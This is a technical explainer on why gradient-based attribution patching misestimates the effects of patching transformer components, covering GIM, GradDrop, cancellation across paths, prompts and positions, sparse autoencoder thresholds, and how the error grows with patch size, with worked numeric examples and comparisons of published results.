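Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), is meant to estimate the joint effect of changing several interacting parts. It changes the backward pass in three ways and leaves the forward pass as it is.

GIM's first change is to divide the attention scores by a temperature of 2 before computing the softmax's gradient. This flattens the weights, so tokens with very small weights count for more and the differences between slopes no longer all cancel.

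Suppose three tokens have attention scores of 6, 6 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. A patch lowers one or both of the high scores by 8, and the table compares the measured change in the head's output with three estimates of it. Each estimate for lowering both scores is the sum of the estimates for lowering each score alone.

| | One score lowered | Both scores lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Measured change | −0.001 | −0.786 |
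| Ordinary gradient | −0.005 | −0.010 |
| Gradient with flattened weights | −0.095 | −0.190 |
| Recomputed softmax, one score at a time | −0.001 | −0.002 |

Flattening the weights moves the estimate closer to the joint effect but further from the single effect. Recomputing the softmax gives the single effect exactly but provides almost no information about the joint one. In the real-model cases that Edin and colleagues selected, the flattened gradient also matched the effect of ablating both scores better than the ordinary gradient did.

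GIM's second change is to treat the scale factor in layer normalisation as a constant. Ablating a component usually shortens the residual stream vector, and normalisation then enlarges what remains, which partly hides the effect of the ablation.

The third change halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that may both depend on the same input, such as a query and a key. In Edin and colleagues' example, an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient predicts 360 because it counts the full effect once through the query and again through the key, so halving it gives the right answer. If a component affected only the key, however, the gradient would correctly predict 180 and GIM would cut the estimate to 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by two is too coarse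 for single components, which may contribute more to one factor than to the other.

### Two tests, opposite verdicts

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on a benchmark that keeps only the highest-scoring edges, replaces the activations on the rest with those from a contrasting prompt, and measures how well the remaining circuit performs. GIM averaged 2.13 (higher is better), compared with 0.93 for edge attribution patching and 1.56 for a version of it that averages gradients over several points between the two prompts. GIM beat both in all eleven combinations of model and task. On the benchmark's second measure, which uses only the absolute size of the scores, GIM tied with the gradient-averaging version. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage may come from distinguishing helpful components from harmful ones.

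The softmax change may not be the main reason for these gains. In a test of which input tokens matter, Edin and colleagues removed GIM's changes one at a time. They replaced tokens with a space, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured how much the output fell. Averaged over five models and six datasets, GIM's score was 0.67. It fell to 0.66 without the softmax change, 0.55 without the constant scale factor and 0.36 without the halving. This test ranks tokens instead of edges, so each change's contribution may differ for circuits.

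Zhang and Wang reached the opposite conclusion when they compared GIM's estimates with the effects of patching one attention head at a time. GIM had a larger error than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, the error on the five most important heads rose from 18% with plain attribution patching to 55% with GIM. The error fell only on the number-comparison task in GPT-2, from 44% to 41%. GIM was also worse at identifying the most important heads in 17 of 18 comparisons. On factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, it found 24% of the top five heads, while plain attribution patching found 46%.

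Both results can hold because the tests measure different things. Zhang and Wang patched each head alone, so if two heads do the same job, the measured effect of each is small and a high estimate for either counts as an error. The circuit benchmark removes everything outside the circuit at once. If a method scored both of those heads near zero, the circuit would leave them out and fail, whereas high scores would keep them in.

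The benchmark's results for actual patching support this explanation. In three of the tests, researchers scored the edges by patching them one at a time. These exact scores did slightly better than GIM on indirect object identification in GPT-2, at 2.30 against 2.24. They did much worse than GIM in a small Qwen model, at 1.21 against 2.02 on the same task and 0.85 against 2.47 on multiple-choice questions. Even perfect estimates of single-edge effects would therefore score below GIM on the two Qwen tests.

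Zhang and Wang also patched heads at their outputs, after the softmax. The estimate therefore didn't involve the patched head's attention weights, and GIM could affect the estimate only by changing the gradient in later parts of the model. Their description of GIM mentions only the softmax change, but they say they followed its public implementation, so it isn't clear how much the other two changes contributed to the errors.

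GIM did better in a smaller test by Zhang and Wang, on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M. It cut the error on attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, and their version of Kramár and colleagues' method cut it to 2.9%. These errors are far smaller than the 22% to 69% that plain attribution patching had on the five most important heads of the same model, so the two tests probably summarise errors differently. The 2.9% is also weak evidence about how well Kramár and colleagues' method works. The published method recomputes the softmax exactly, but Zhang and Wang had to write their own version, which they describe as making the softmax linear in the backward pass.

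Attention self-repair can still cause errors when a researcher patches a single component. An early head may write to the keys of two redundant tokens, so patching it lowers both scores together, as in the last column of the example. The ordinary gradient then misses most of the effect, and GIM's estimate is closer. Edin and colleagues say that the right choice between the two methods depends on whether a patch changes several interacting scores or only one. GIM assumes that a patch always changes all of them, which they call naive. This assumption is hard to replace because the number of paths from an early component to the later attention scores grows exponentially with depth.

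## What happens when a component's contributions cancel?

An estimate can be far too small even when no softmax between the component and the output is saturated. A component often affects the output through several paths, and if some raise the metric while others lower it, the total effect can be much smaller than the effects along individual paths. The gradient sums the estimates for all the paths, so a modest error on one path can be as large as the total effect.

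### A small difference between two large numbers

Suppose that patching a neuron raises the metric by 1.00 through its direct effect and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, so the measured effect is 0.10. The direct path is close to linear, so we can assume the gradient estimates it correctly. The indirect path is nonlinear. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99 instead of −0.90, and the estimated total effect is 0.01. This is a tenth of the measured effect, although neither part is off by more than 10%.

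The error grows by the ratio of the indirect effect to the total:

10% × 0.90 / 0.10 = 90%

| Error in the size of the indirect effect | Estimated indirect effect | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% too small | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| None | −0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10% too large | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| 20% too large | −1.08 | −0.08 |
| 30% too large | −1.17 | −0.17 |

Only errors close to 11% hide the neuron. An error of 30% gives the wrong sign but also makes the estimate larger in absolute size than the measured effect, so a researcher who patches components in order of estimated effect size would still reach the neuron early. Kramár and colleagues call such false negatives brittle because a slight disturbance to the calculation exposes them.

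### GradDrop, step by step

Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, deliberately alters the gradient calculation. The gradient is a sum over paths, each of which passes through some subset of the later layers. A neuron in the third of 12 layers has nine layers after it, so there are 2⁹ = 512 paths, including the direct path that skips all nine.

GradDrop picks one layer and repeats the backward pass with the gradient set to zero on everything that layer adds to the residual stream. This deletes all paths through the layer and leaves the rest alone. The result estimates what the patch would do if that layer's output were frozen at its value in the base run. GradDrop does this for each of the model's L layers in turn, takes the absolute value of each estimate, averages them, and multiplies by L/(L − 1):

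score = 1/(L − 1) · Σ |estimate with layer ℓ dropped|, summed over all L layers

The rescaling is needed because one of the L layers is the component's own. Dropping that layer deletes every path, so that estimate is always zero.

Suppose that the neuron in the example is in layer 3 of 12 and that its whole indirect effect passes through layer 9.

| Layer dropped | Absolute estimate |
|---|---|
| Layer 3 (its own) | 0 |
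| Layer 9 | 1.00 |
| Each of the other ten | 0.01 |

The estimates add up to 1.10, and dividing by 11 gives a score of 0.10. This matches the measured effect only by coincidence. In a 32-layer model, the same neuron would score (1.00 + 30 × 0.01) / 31 = 0.04, which is still four times the plain estimate, so the neuron ranks higher.

GradDrop should do little harm to the estimates for other components, because most of them depend on only a few later layers. If five layers out of 32 matter to a component, dropping any of 26 others leaves its estimate unchanged, so its score is at least 84% of the plain estimate. The score could reach three times the plain estimate only if the absolute contributions of the separate paths added up to more than ten times the size of their signed sum. Kramár and colleagues think that is unlikely for most components. They ultimately rely on their experiments, in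 which GradDrop either reduced the number of false negatives or left it unchanged.

### What GradDrop costs

GradDrop takes L backward passes on top of ordinary attribution patching. Dropping a layer changes the gradient only at that layer and earlier ones, so each pass can start there and reuse the ordinary gradient for later layers. This reduces the extra compute to the equivalent of (L + 1)/2 full backward passes. For a 32-layer model such as Pythia-2.8B, that is 16.5 backward passes, or roughly the compute of 33 forward passes, for each pair of prompts.

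This hardly matters when patching thousands of components, but it does when looking for only the top few. Kramár and colleagues' summary measure gives heavy weight to finding the first few components, so adding GradDrop often scored worse on it than recomputing the softmax alone.

GradDrop's score is also less meaningful, despite the extra computation. Each of the L estimates predicts the result of a specific experiment, patching the component while freezing one layer, but the average of their absolute values doesn't predict the result of any experiment. The average has no sign, and as the example shows, it depends on how many layers the model has. It is also positive for a component whose contributions really do cancel and whose measured effect is zero. GradDrop is therefore useful for deciding what to patch, but not for estimating effect sizes.

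### Evidence that cancellation was the cause

To check whether cancellation explained the false negatives, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. A ratio far above 1 means that later layers undo most of what the neuron does directly. In the example, the ratio is 10. For the three worst neuron false negatives that GradDrop corrected in Pythia-12B, on the prompts about cities and countries, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median ratio was 0 over all neurons, most of which have no direct effect, and 0.77 over those that have one.

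Two of the three neurons fit the explanation well, but the neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect to cancel. Its indirect paths may cancel each other, which GradDrop can also disrupt, but the ratio doesn't measure this kind of cancellation. Three neurons on one pair of prompts are weak evidence about how common the problem is.

Zhang and colleagues later found almost no benefit from using GradDrop scores to choose which neurons to patch in Gemma-2-9B, with the ordinary estimates kept for the rest. On indirect object identification, the remaining error was 1.286% of the total measured effect, compared with 1.292% when they chose neurons by the ordinary estimates. The difference was just as small on their other two tasks, and GradDrop took longer on all three. However, average error over 14,336 neurons is a poor test of a method meant to find the few that ordinary estimates miss.

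Zhang and Wang instead detect the problem with a reliability score, which divides the second-order term of the Taylor expansion by the first-order estimate. Cancellation raises the score by shrinking the denominator. If curvature causes the whole error in the example, the score is 0.09 / 0.01 = 9, far above the 0.3 at which they recommend a closer look.

Estimating edges instead of components removes much of the need for GradDrop. The neuron's direct edge to the output would score +1.00 and its edge into layer 9 would score −0.99, so both would rank near the top. Kramár and colleagues leave GradDrop out of the method they recommend for edges, both for this reason and because it would multiply the main part of the compute by about L/2.

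### Why many prompts help

A component's effects rarely cancel almost perfectly on two prompts in a row. For example, the neuron's direct effect might always be 1.00 while its indirect effect is −0.90, −0.60 and −0.30 on three prompts, with the gradient overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% each time.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
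| Estimate | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

The estimate is 90% too small on the first prompt but only 15% too small on average. This leaves little error in the average for GradDrop to correct, and GradDrop needs extra backward passes for every pair of prompts. Kramár and colleagues recommend GradDrop for single pairs. For sets of prompts, they recommend recomputing the softmax for attention components and using plain attribution patching for neurons.

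This works only if the degree of cancellation varies across prompts. If later layers offset the same share of a component's effect on every prompt, as a consistent backup head might, every estimate is too small, and so is their average.

### Cancellation between prompts

Averaging over prompts can also cancel a component's effects, because the component may raise the metric on some prompts and lower it on others. Suppose a patch has measured effects of +1.00 on one prompt and −0.80 on another, and the gradient estimates them as +1.00 and −0.98. The average measured effect is +0.10, but the average estimate is only +0.01.

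| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | +1.00 | −0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Estimate | +1.00 | −0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The ordinary average of the estimates is ten times too small, just as it was when two paths cancelled. Taking absolute values first prevents this, and both Syed and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues do so. To see how often effects cancel across prompts, Kramár and colleagues computed a cancellation ratio for each component from its measured effects:

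1 − |sum of effects| / sum of |effects|

The ratio is 0 if the effects all have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. Here it is 1 − 0.20/1.80 = 0.89. The paper found frequent cancellation on indirect object identification, but did not test how many false negatives it would have caused.

The ordinary average estimates how much patching every prompt would change the mean of the metric. The average of absolute values estimates how far the patch moves the metric on a typical prompt, in either direction. In the table, the average of absolute values is 0.99, which is close to the actual typical movement of 0.90 but almost ten times the actual change in the mean. Which average to use depends on whether a component that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half counts as important.

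Averaging absolute values also discards the sign and keeps noise that would otherwise average out. If a component has no effect and its estimates are random errors with standard deviation σ, their ordinary average approaches zero as the number of prompts grows. If the errors are normally distributed, the average of their absolute values instead approaches about 0.8σ.

Averaging over prompts dilutes the effect of a component that matters on only a few of them, whether or not the average keeps the sign of each effect. Kramár and colleagues saw some components that responded only to one particular name.

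### Cancellation between token positions

A component's estimates can also cancel within a single prompt when a researcher sums them over token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another. The sum is 0, so the edge ranks last even though it has the strongest effect at any single position. Taking absolute values before summing avoids this but can favour edges with small effects at many positions. For example, an edge that scores 1.5 at each of two positions then outranks one that scores 2 at a single position.

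How the scores are combined affects which edges of GPT-2 small rank highest on indirect object identification. One ranking summed the absolute scores over positions and prompts. Another summed the signed scores over positions before taking absolute values, so positive and negative scores could cancel. Of the top 1% of edges in one ranking, 17.1% were missing from the other, compared with 3.9% when the same method was used on different subsets of the prompts. Replacing the sum over positions with the largest absolute score at any position changed 17.5% of the top 1%.

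These comparisons are between estimates, so they can't show which ranking is closest to measured effects. The closest ranking depends on the experiment. If the experiment patches an edge at every position at once, the signed sum is the correct first-order estimate, and if the contributions are 100 and −100, the patch may well do almost nothing. If it patches the edge at one position, only that position's score is relevant.

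Haklay and colleagues' position-aware edge attribution patching scores each edge separately at each position, and also scores the connections that attention makes between positions. When one query, key or value is patched, the method recomputes the head's output exactly, much as Kramár and colleagues' softmax correction does.

They then built circuits by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the edge with the largest absolute score that connected to the circuit so far. On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, position-aware circuits needed orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary circuits to match the full model's behaviour about as well. At small sizes, position-aware circuits also did better on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and on a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B.

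It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from avoiding cancellation. An ordinary circuit has to include each chosen edge at every position, which makes it larger even if the scores are perfect. The position-aware circuits also include connections between positions that the ordinary ones don't separate.

The method does not remove cancellation entirely. Prompts differ in length, so Haklay and colleagues divide them into spans with the same role, such as the event in "The war lasted from" and "The Black Plague lasted from". They add the signed scores within each span, average the result over prompts, and take absolute values only when choosing edges. Positive and negative effects can therefore still cancel between the tokens of a span and between prompts. The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt, so they split the indirect object identification data into two sets according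 to which name came first. A single set would have required putting both names in one span and mixing their scores.

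## What does a gradient miss when features switch on and off?

An attention head produces an output on every prompt, but most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given prompt. An intervention can switch features on or off, and a gradient doesn't capture this because it describes only small changes.

A sparse autoencoder computes each feature's activation in two steps. It first computes a score by taking the dot product of the model's activation vector with a learned vector and adding a constant. An activation function then converts the scores into activations, most of which are zero. The autoencoder never exactly rebuilds the model's activation vector from the active features, and researchers call the difference the error term.

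### Activations with a threshold

Three activation functions are common. ReLU keeps positive scores and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, so the activation is either zero or larger than the threshold. TopK keeps the k largest positive scores, so its threshold is the kth largest score and varies by input. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied public TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M that keep 16 of their 32,768 features at each token.

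With all three functions, an active feature's activation changes by exactly as much as its score, so the slope is 1. An inactive feature's activation stays at zero when the score changes slightly, so the slope is 0, whether the score is just below the threshold or far below it.

For example, a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 2 might have a score of 2.4, of which an earlier component contributes 1.0. Ablating that component lowers the score to 1.4, below the threshold, so the activation falls to 0, but the gradient predicts a fall only to 1.4. Another feature with the same threshold might have a score of 1.9 because one component contributes −1.5. Ablating that component raises the score to 3.4, so the activation jumps from 0 to 3.4, but the gradient predicts no change.

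| | Score before | Score after | Measured change in activation | Change predicted by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active feature loses an input of 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 | −2.4 | −1.0 |
| Inactive feature loses an input of −1.5 | 1.9 | 3.4 | +3.4 | 0 |

The gradient works better when a feature switches off than when it switches on. If the score stays positive as the feature switches off, the error is the activation that the estimate fails to remove, which is always smaller than the threshold. The estimate also has the right sign, so the feature can still appear in a ranking. When a feature switches on, the estimate is zero, so the error is the entire new activation, which is larger than the threshold, and the feature lands at the bottom of any ranking.

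With ReLU, the gradient would have predicted the right answer in both cases, because all the scores are positive. Its prediction is wrong only when a score crosses zero, and the error equals how far the score goes past zero, so a small change in the score can cause only a small error. With JumpReLU, a change of 0.02 can switch off a feature whose score is 2.01.

With TopK, a feature can switch on even though its own score stays the same. Suppose k is 2 and three features have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9. Lowering the second score by 0.2 switches the second feature off and switches the third on, with an activation of 2.9. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.2 in the second feature and no change in the third.

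### The effect of a feature on the output

The zero slope relates an inactive feature's activation to its score. The slope of the metric with respect to the activation is a separate quantity, and it is usually not zero even if the feature is inactive. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give the formula

∂M/∂f = ∇M · v

where f is the feature's activation, v is its direction, and ∇M is the gradient of the metric with respect to the model's activation vector. Ablating a feature subtracts f times v from that vector, and the estimated effect is −f times this slope. For an inactive feature the estimate is zero, which is correct, since there is nothing to remove.

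The thresholds of other features don't affect this estimate either, because the later layers contain no autoencoders. Those layers respond to the ablation through the model's own attention, normalisation and neurons. To get gradients for many features at once, Marks and colleagues insert autoencoders into the model, but the gradient bypasses them on its way back to earlier layers. The researchers also hold each error term fixed, because otherwise it would change to cancel any change in a feature, and every feature's gradient would be zero.

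We should therefore expect the estimates for features to be about as good as those for other small parts of the model, and measurements support this. Marks and colleagues compared estimated and measured effects in Pythia-70M on 30 inputs such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". They patched single features and error terms at single token positions. In their scatter plots, attribution patching was generally accurate but underestimated some effects in the first MLP layer and the early layers' residual stream. For those components, averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations (integrated gradients) was much more accurate, so they used it in their main experiments.

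Nanda had found poor estimates in similar places in GPT-2 small, when patching the full residual stream or the first MLP layer. Patching a single feature would normally be a smaller change than either of these. But the autoencoder for Pythia's first MLP layer averages only five active features per token, compared with 69 to 160 in the other MLP layers. Each active feature in the first layer makes up a large share of the layer's output, which may explain why patching one can still be a large change.

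Zhang and Wang measured the fit for GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They used 50 prompts and JumpReLU autoencoders with 24,576 features, trained on the residual stream at two layers. They kept every feature that had a measurable effect when patched, about 2,500 at each layer.

| | Pearson correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 0.9999 | 0.000048 |
| Layer 9 | 0.9996 | 0.000669 |

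These are the closest matches reported for any type of component in GPT-2 small, but they are weaker evidence than they look. A few large effects can dominate a correlation, and the average error is hard to judge without knowing the typical size of an effect. Zhang and Wang also leave the extra curvature from the autoencoder's own activation function to future work. They measured effects on the output, so their test did not involve the thresholds of later features.

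The widest comparison comes from Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* They tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one residual-stream autoencoder for each, on tasks such as naming a country's capital and two-digit subtraction. They ablated single features and checked whether the gradient had correctly predicted if the log-probability of the correct answer would rise or fall.

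| | Ablations with correctly predicted sign |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% |

A linear model fitted to the features' activations and the output got the sign of the effect right in only 17% to 35% of cases. Features that look important from their activations often have little effect. In one example, which Guo and colleagues picked after seeing their overall results, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method that uses only activations ranked one feature first and another 23rd. Ablating the top-ranked feature removed a vector four times as long as ablating the 23rd, but barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient closely predicted both results.

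Correct signs don't guarantee that the gradient finds the most important feature. Guo and colleagues also steered the models by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation vector. Among the candidates the statistical method had picked out, the feature with the largest estimate had the largest steering effect in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task.

Steering also shows why ablating an active feature is often easier to predict than switching on an inactive one, even when no thresholds are involved. Ablation removes only the existing activation, but a researcher who switches a feature on can choose any strength. For small steps, the median ratio of measured to estimated effect was between 1.000 and 1.001 in all four models. When Guo and colleagues scaled the step to the feature's highest observed activation, the estimate still had the right sign for nearly all features.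 At five times that strength, it was off by more than half for most features.

Sparse activity can also cause errors when researchers average activations and slopes separately over prompts. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on one prompt out of ten and 0 on the rest, and the metric's slope is 0.5 on that prompt and 0 on the others. Ablating the feature lowers the metric by 2 on that prompt, or 0.2 on average. Multiplying the average activation, 0.4, by the average slope, 0.05, predicts a drop of only 0.02. The difference is the covariance between activation and slope, which was larger than the product of the averages for a substantial share of the features Guo and colleagues examined. Multiplying activation by slope on each prompt before averaging avoids this error.

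### The effect of one feature on another

Thresholds do matter for predicting how ablating one feature changes the activation of another. Li tested this with pairs of autoencoders on consecutive layers of small Pythia models. At 512 token positions, Li ablated each active feature in the earlier layer, one at a time, and recorded how the next layer's features changed. The error is the size of the difference between the predicted and true changes across all the next layer's features, divided by the size of the true change, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and predicting no change scores 1.

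In five pairs of TopK autoencoders, ablating one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. The ordinary linear prediction assumes the same features stay active, and its median error was between 0.74 and 0.80, only slightly better than predicting no change. The features that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared size of the true change. The activation of a typical switching feature changed about six to ten times as much as its score did.

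For the same model and layers, the median error was 0.79 with TopK autoencoders and 0.075 with ReLU autoencoders. Ablation pushed at least one ReLU feature across zero in 69% of cases, but such features accounted for only 5% of the change, as we would expect because ReLU has no jump at zero. The two sets of autoencoders also differed in training and in how accurately they reconstructed the model's activations, but those differences are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

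Li's correction keeps the linear prediction of the scores but computes it for every feature, active or not, and then reapplies the TopK rule. That change alone reduced the median error on the TopK pairs to between 0.03 and 0.13, so most of the original error came from features switching on or off, and little from the curvature of the layer in between. However, the correction was slightly less accurate than the ordinary prediction when Li ablated all 16 active features at once in the main Pythia-70M pair. On a GPU, it also took 3.5 times as long as recomputing the layer for the 48 interventions Li ran at each position.

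Better predictions of the features did not lead to better predictions of the output. Li inserted the predicted activations into Pythia-70M, measured how much the logit difference between two verb forms changed, and compared this with the change that the real ablation caused.

| Prediction | Mean absolute error (logits) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary linear prediction | 0.146 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Linear prediction with TopK applied again | 0.285 |

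The likely reason is that much of the switching happens in the autoencoder's description of the model, while the model itself changes less. When one TopK feature replaces another, the rebuilt vector loses one direction and gains another, each with a size near the threshold, even if the model's own vector has barely moved. The error term would change to make up the difference, but Li's test held it at its original value, so the jumps reached the output in full. At the median, the switching features alone amounted to a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the model's vector. This test covered only one task and one pair of autoencoders, but it is a reason for caution about treating a feature that switches on as an event inside the model.

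### Features that matter because they are off

Sometimes explaining a model's behavior requires knowing why a feature was inactive. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe how features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To explain why the model answers a question, or why it invents an answer, a researcher needs to know what kept the "can't answer" features off. But the paper's attribution graphs, which show the linear contributions between features on one prompt, include only active features. Researchers can add an inactive feature if they already suspect it matters, but there are tens of millions to choose from.

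Ameisen and colleagues address this problem by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known entity, such as Michael Jordan, and one about an unknown entity, such as "Michael Batkin". They look at the features that are active on at least one prompt in each pair. These include the "can't answer" features, which are active on the prompt about the unknown entity.

The inactive feature in the earlier example can serve as a simple model of this. Suppose it is a "can't answer" feature and its inhibiting input of −1.5 comes from a "known name" feature. The "can't answer" feature scores 1.9 on the Jordan prompt, where it is off, and 3.4 on the Batkin prompt, where the inhibition is missing. Suppose also that each unit of its activation lowers the metric by 0.5, where a higher metric favours giving an answer.

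| Intervention | Base prompt | Quantity | Measured change | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate "can't answer" | Jordan | Metric | 0 | 0 |
| Patch in "can't answer" from Batkin | Jordan | Metric | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Ablate "known name" | Jordan | "Can't answer" activation | +3.4 | 0 |
| Patch in "known name" from Jordan | Batkin | "Can't answer" activation | −3.4 | −1.5 |

Ablation on the Jordan prompt alone doesn't show that the "can't answer" feature matters. With the contrasting prompt, the feature's patch difference is 3.4 instead of 0, and its estimated effect is large. But the contrast doesn't show what suppresses the feature if the gradient comes from the Jordan run. Marks and colleagues estimate the effect of an edge between two features as the product of three quantities: the upstream feature's patch difference, the slope of the downstream activation with respect to the upstream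 one, and the slope of the metric with respect to the downstream activation. The second quantity is zero whenever the downstream feature is inactive in the base run. Taking the gradient on the Batkin prompt fixes this because the "can't answer" feature is active there. The resulting estimate of −1.5 is less than half the size of the measured change, but it has the right sign and identifies the suppressor.

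Suppression is also easy to miss when researchers look for connections that hold across many prompts. Ameisen and colleagues note that researchers might try to remove spurious connections by keeping only pairs of features that are active together. This filter would discard the connection between a feature and one it reliably suppresses, because the two are rarely active at the same time.

Contrasting prompts work only if the researcher can guess which contrast matters. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active. Li's results suggest that a gradient can find many of them, at least one layer ahead in small models. Li applied the TopK rule to the predicted scores and identified the features that switched on, with a precision of 80% to 90% and a recall of 82% to 92%. Simpler rules did much worse on the main Pythia-70M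 pair, even when Li supplied the number of features that would switch on. Choosing the inactive features closest to the threshold gave a precision of 43%, and the features with the largest predicted increase in score almost never switched on. Finding a suppressed feature requires both its distance from the threshold and its predicted change, and the usual gradient of the activation contains neither.

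## How does the error grow with the size of the change?

Even a tiny patch can make the gradient estimate badly wrong if it pushes a feature across its threshold. Most other functions inside a transformer are smooth, so the error grows gradually with the size of the patch, at a rate that depends on the higher-order Taylor terms that attribution patching drops.

### The leading error is quadratic

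Subtracting the estimate from the measured effect leaves

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The term δᵀHδ multiplies each pair of entries in the patch difference δ by the matching second derivative and adds up the results. Doubling δ doubles both entries in each pair, so this term quadruples, while the first-order estimate only doubles.

The remainder exists because the curvature can change on the way from a to a′. Zhang and Wang write it as

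remainder = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) δᵀ[H(a + tδ) − H(a)]δ dt

If the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance along this path, the difference in brackets is at most L₃t‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the patch difference. The integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so the remainder is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6. Halving a patch therefore halves the estimate, quarters the quadratic term and cuts the bound on the remainder to an eighth. For small patches, the error as a share of the estimate is roughly proportional to the size of the patch.

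The earlier example, M(a) = 2a − 0.5a², has a slope of 1 at a = 1 and a constant second derivative of −1. The remainder is therefore zero, and the error is exactly the quadratic term, −½δ².

| Patch from a = 1 to | Estimate | Measured effect | Error | Error as a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.105 | −0.005 | 5% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.625 | −0.125 | 25% |
| 0 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 50% |
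| −1 | −2 | −4 | −2 | 100% |

The remainder can dominate when attention is saturated. In the earlier example, a patch lowered the gap between attention scores from 6 to −2, and the weight on the token fell by 0.878. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.020 and the quadratic term adds another 0.079, so together they miss almost 90% of the change.

When a metric measures distance from the base run's own predictions, every first-order estimate is zero, so the quadratic term is the leading part of the effect. The measured effect of a small patch therefore grows with the square of its size.

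### The curve between the two runs

Researchers can observe the curvature directly by moving the activation from a to a′ in small steps. Write f(λ) for the change in the metric after a fraction λ of the patch. The estimate is the initial slope, f′(0), and the measured effect is f(1). The error is

f(1) − f′(0) = ∫₀¹ (1 − λ) f″(λ) dλ

The factor 1 − λ gives the most weight to curvature near the base run. If the curve is concave, its slope keeps falling, so f″ and the error are both negative. The gradient then overestimates a rise and underestimates a fall. In the quadratic example, it therefore predicted +2 for a measured rise of 1.5 and −1 for a measured fall of 1.5.

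Syed and colleagues found concave curves like this for the outliers in their docstring test. All but the worst of the outliers they plotted were edges that start at the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens and their positions. They suggest that the curve bends because a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input. The full patch swaps one real embedding for another, but the gradient describes the first small step towards such an average. Nanda gave a similar explanation for the poor estimates in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small.

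### Later layers or the next nonlinearity?

Kramár and colleagues traced many of their false negatives to the nonlinearity directly after the component, such as the softmax that a query or key feeds into. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes instead from how the later layers respond.

For a single neuron, calculus separates the two sources. Let z be the neuron's input, f the activation function that turns it into the neuron's output, and G the function that the later layers apply to that output. Then M(z) = G(f(z)), and

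M″ = G″ · (f′)² + G′ · f″

The part that contains f″ comes from the neuron's own activation function, and the part that contains G″ comes from the later layers.

Zhang and Wang compared M″, the curvature of the whole network, with f″, the local curvature. Across three model families, M″ was 2 to 66 times as large as f″, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with f″ gave an error above 750%, far worse than leaving them uncorrected. Their explanation is that most of the path after a neuron is linear, so the output inherits little of the neuron's curvature, while interactions between later layers add curvature that a local formula can't capture.

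This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the neuron's contribution to the curvature is f″ multiplied by G′, the slope of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. G′ varies between neurons, so f″ could correlate poorly with M″ even if the activation function caused all of the curvature. The two results are also hard to reconcile. If f″ were always at most half of M″, a correction based on it could raise the error by at most about half, not to 750%. The ratio of f″ to M″ must therefore vary widely between neurons, and f″ must often be larger than M″.

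Zhang and Wang's measurements of different components allow a better test. They list the median relative error of plain attribution patching for each type:

| Model | Head outputs | Neuron outputs | Neuron inputs | Larger components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 5.1% | – | 32.8% | 42.1% (residual stream) |
| Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 4.3% | 35.2% | 45.4% (residual stream) |
| Pythia-2.8B | – | 6.2% | 35.4% | – |
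| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | – | – | 45.6% (MLP layer output) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | – | – | – |

These medians cover all the components tested, including many with small effects, so they are lower than the errors on the five most important heads.

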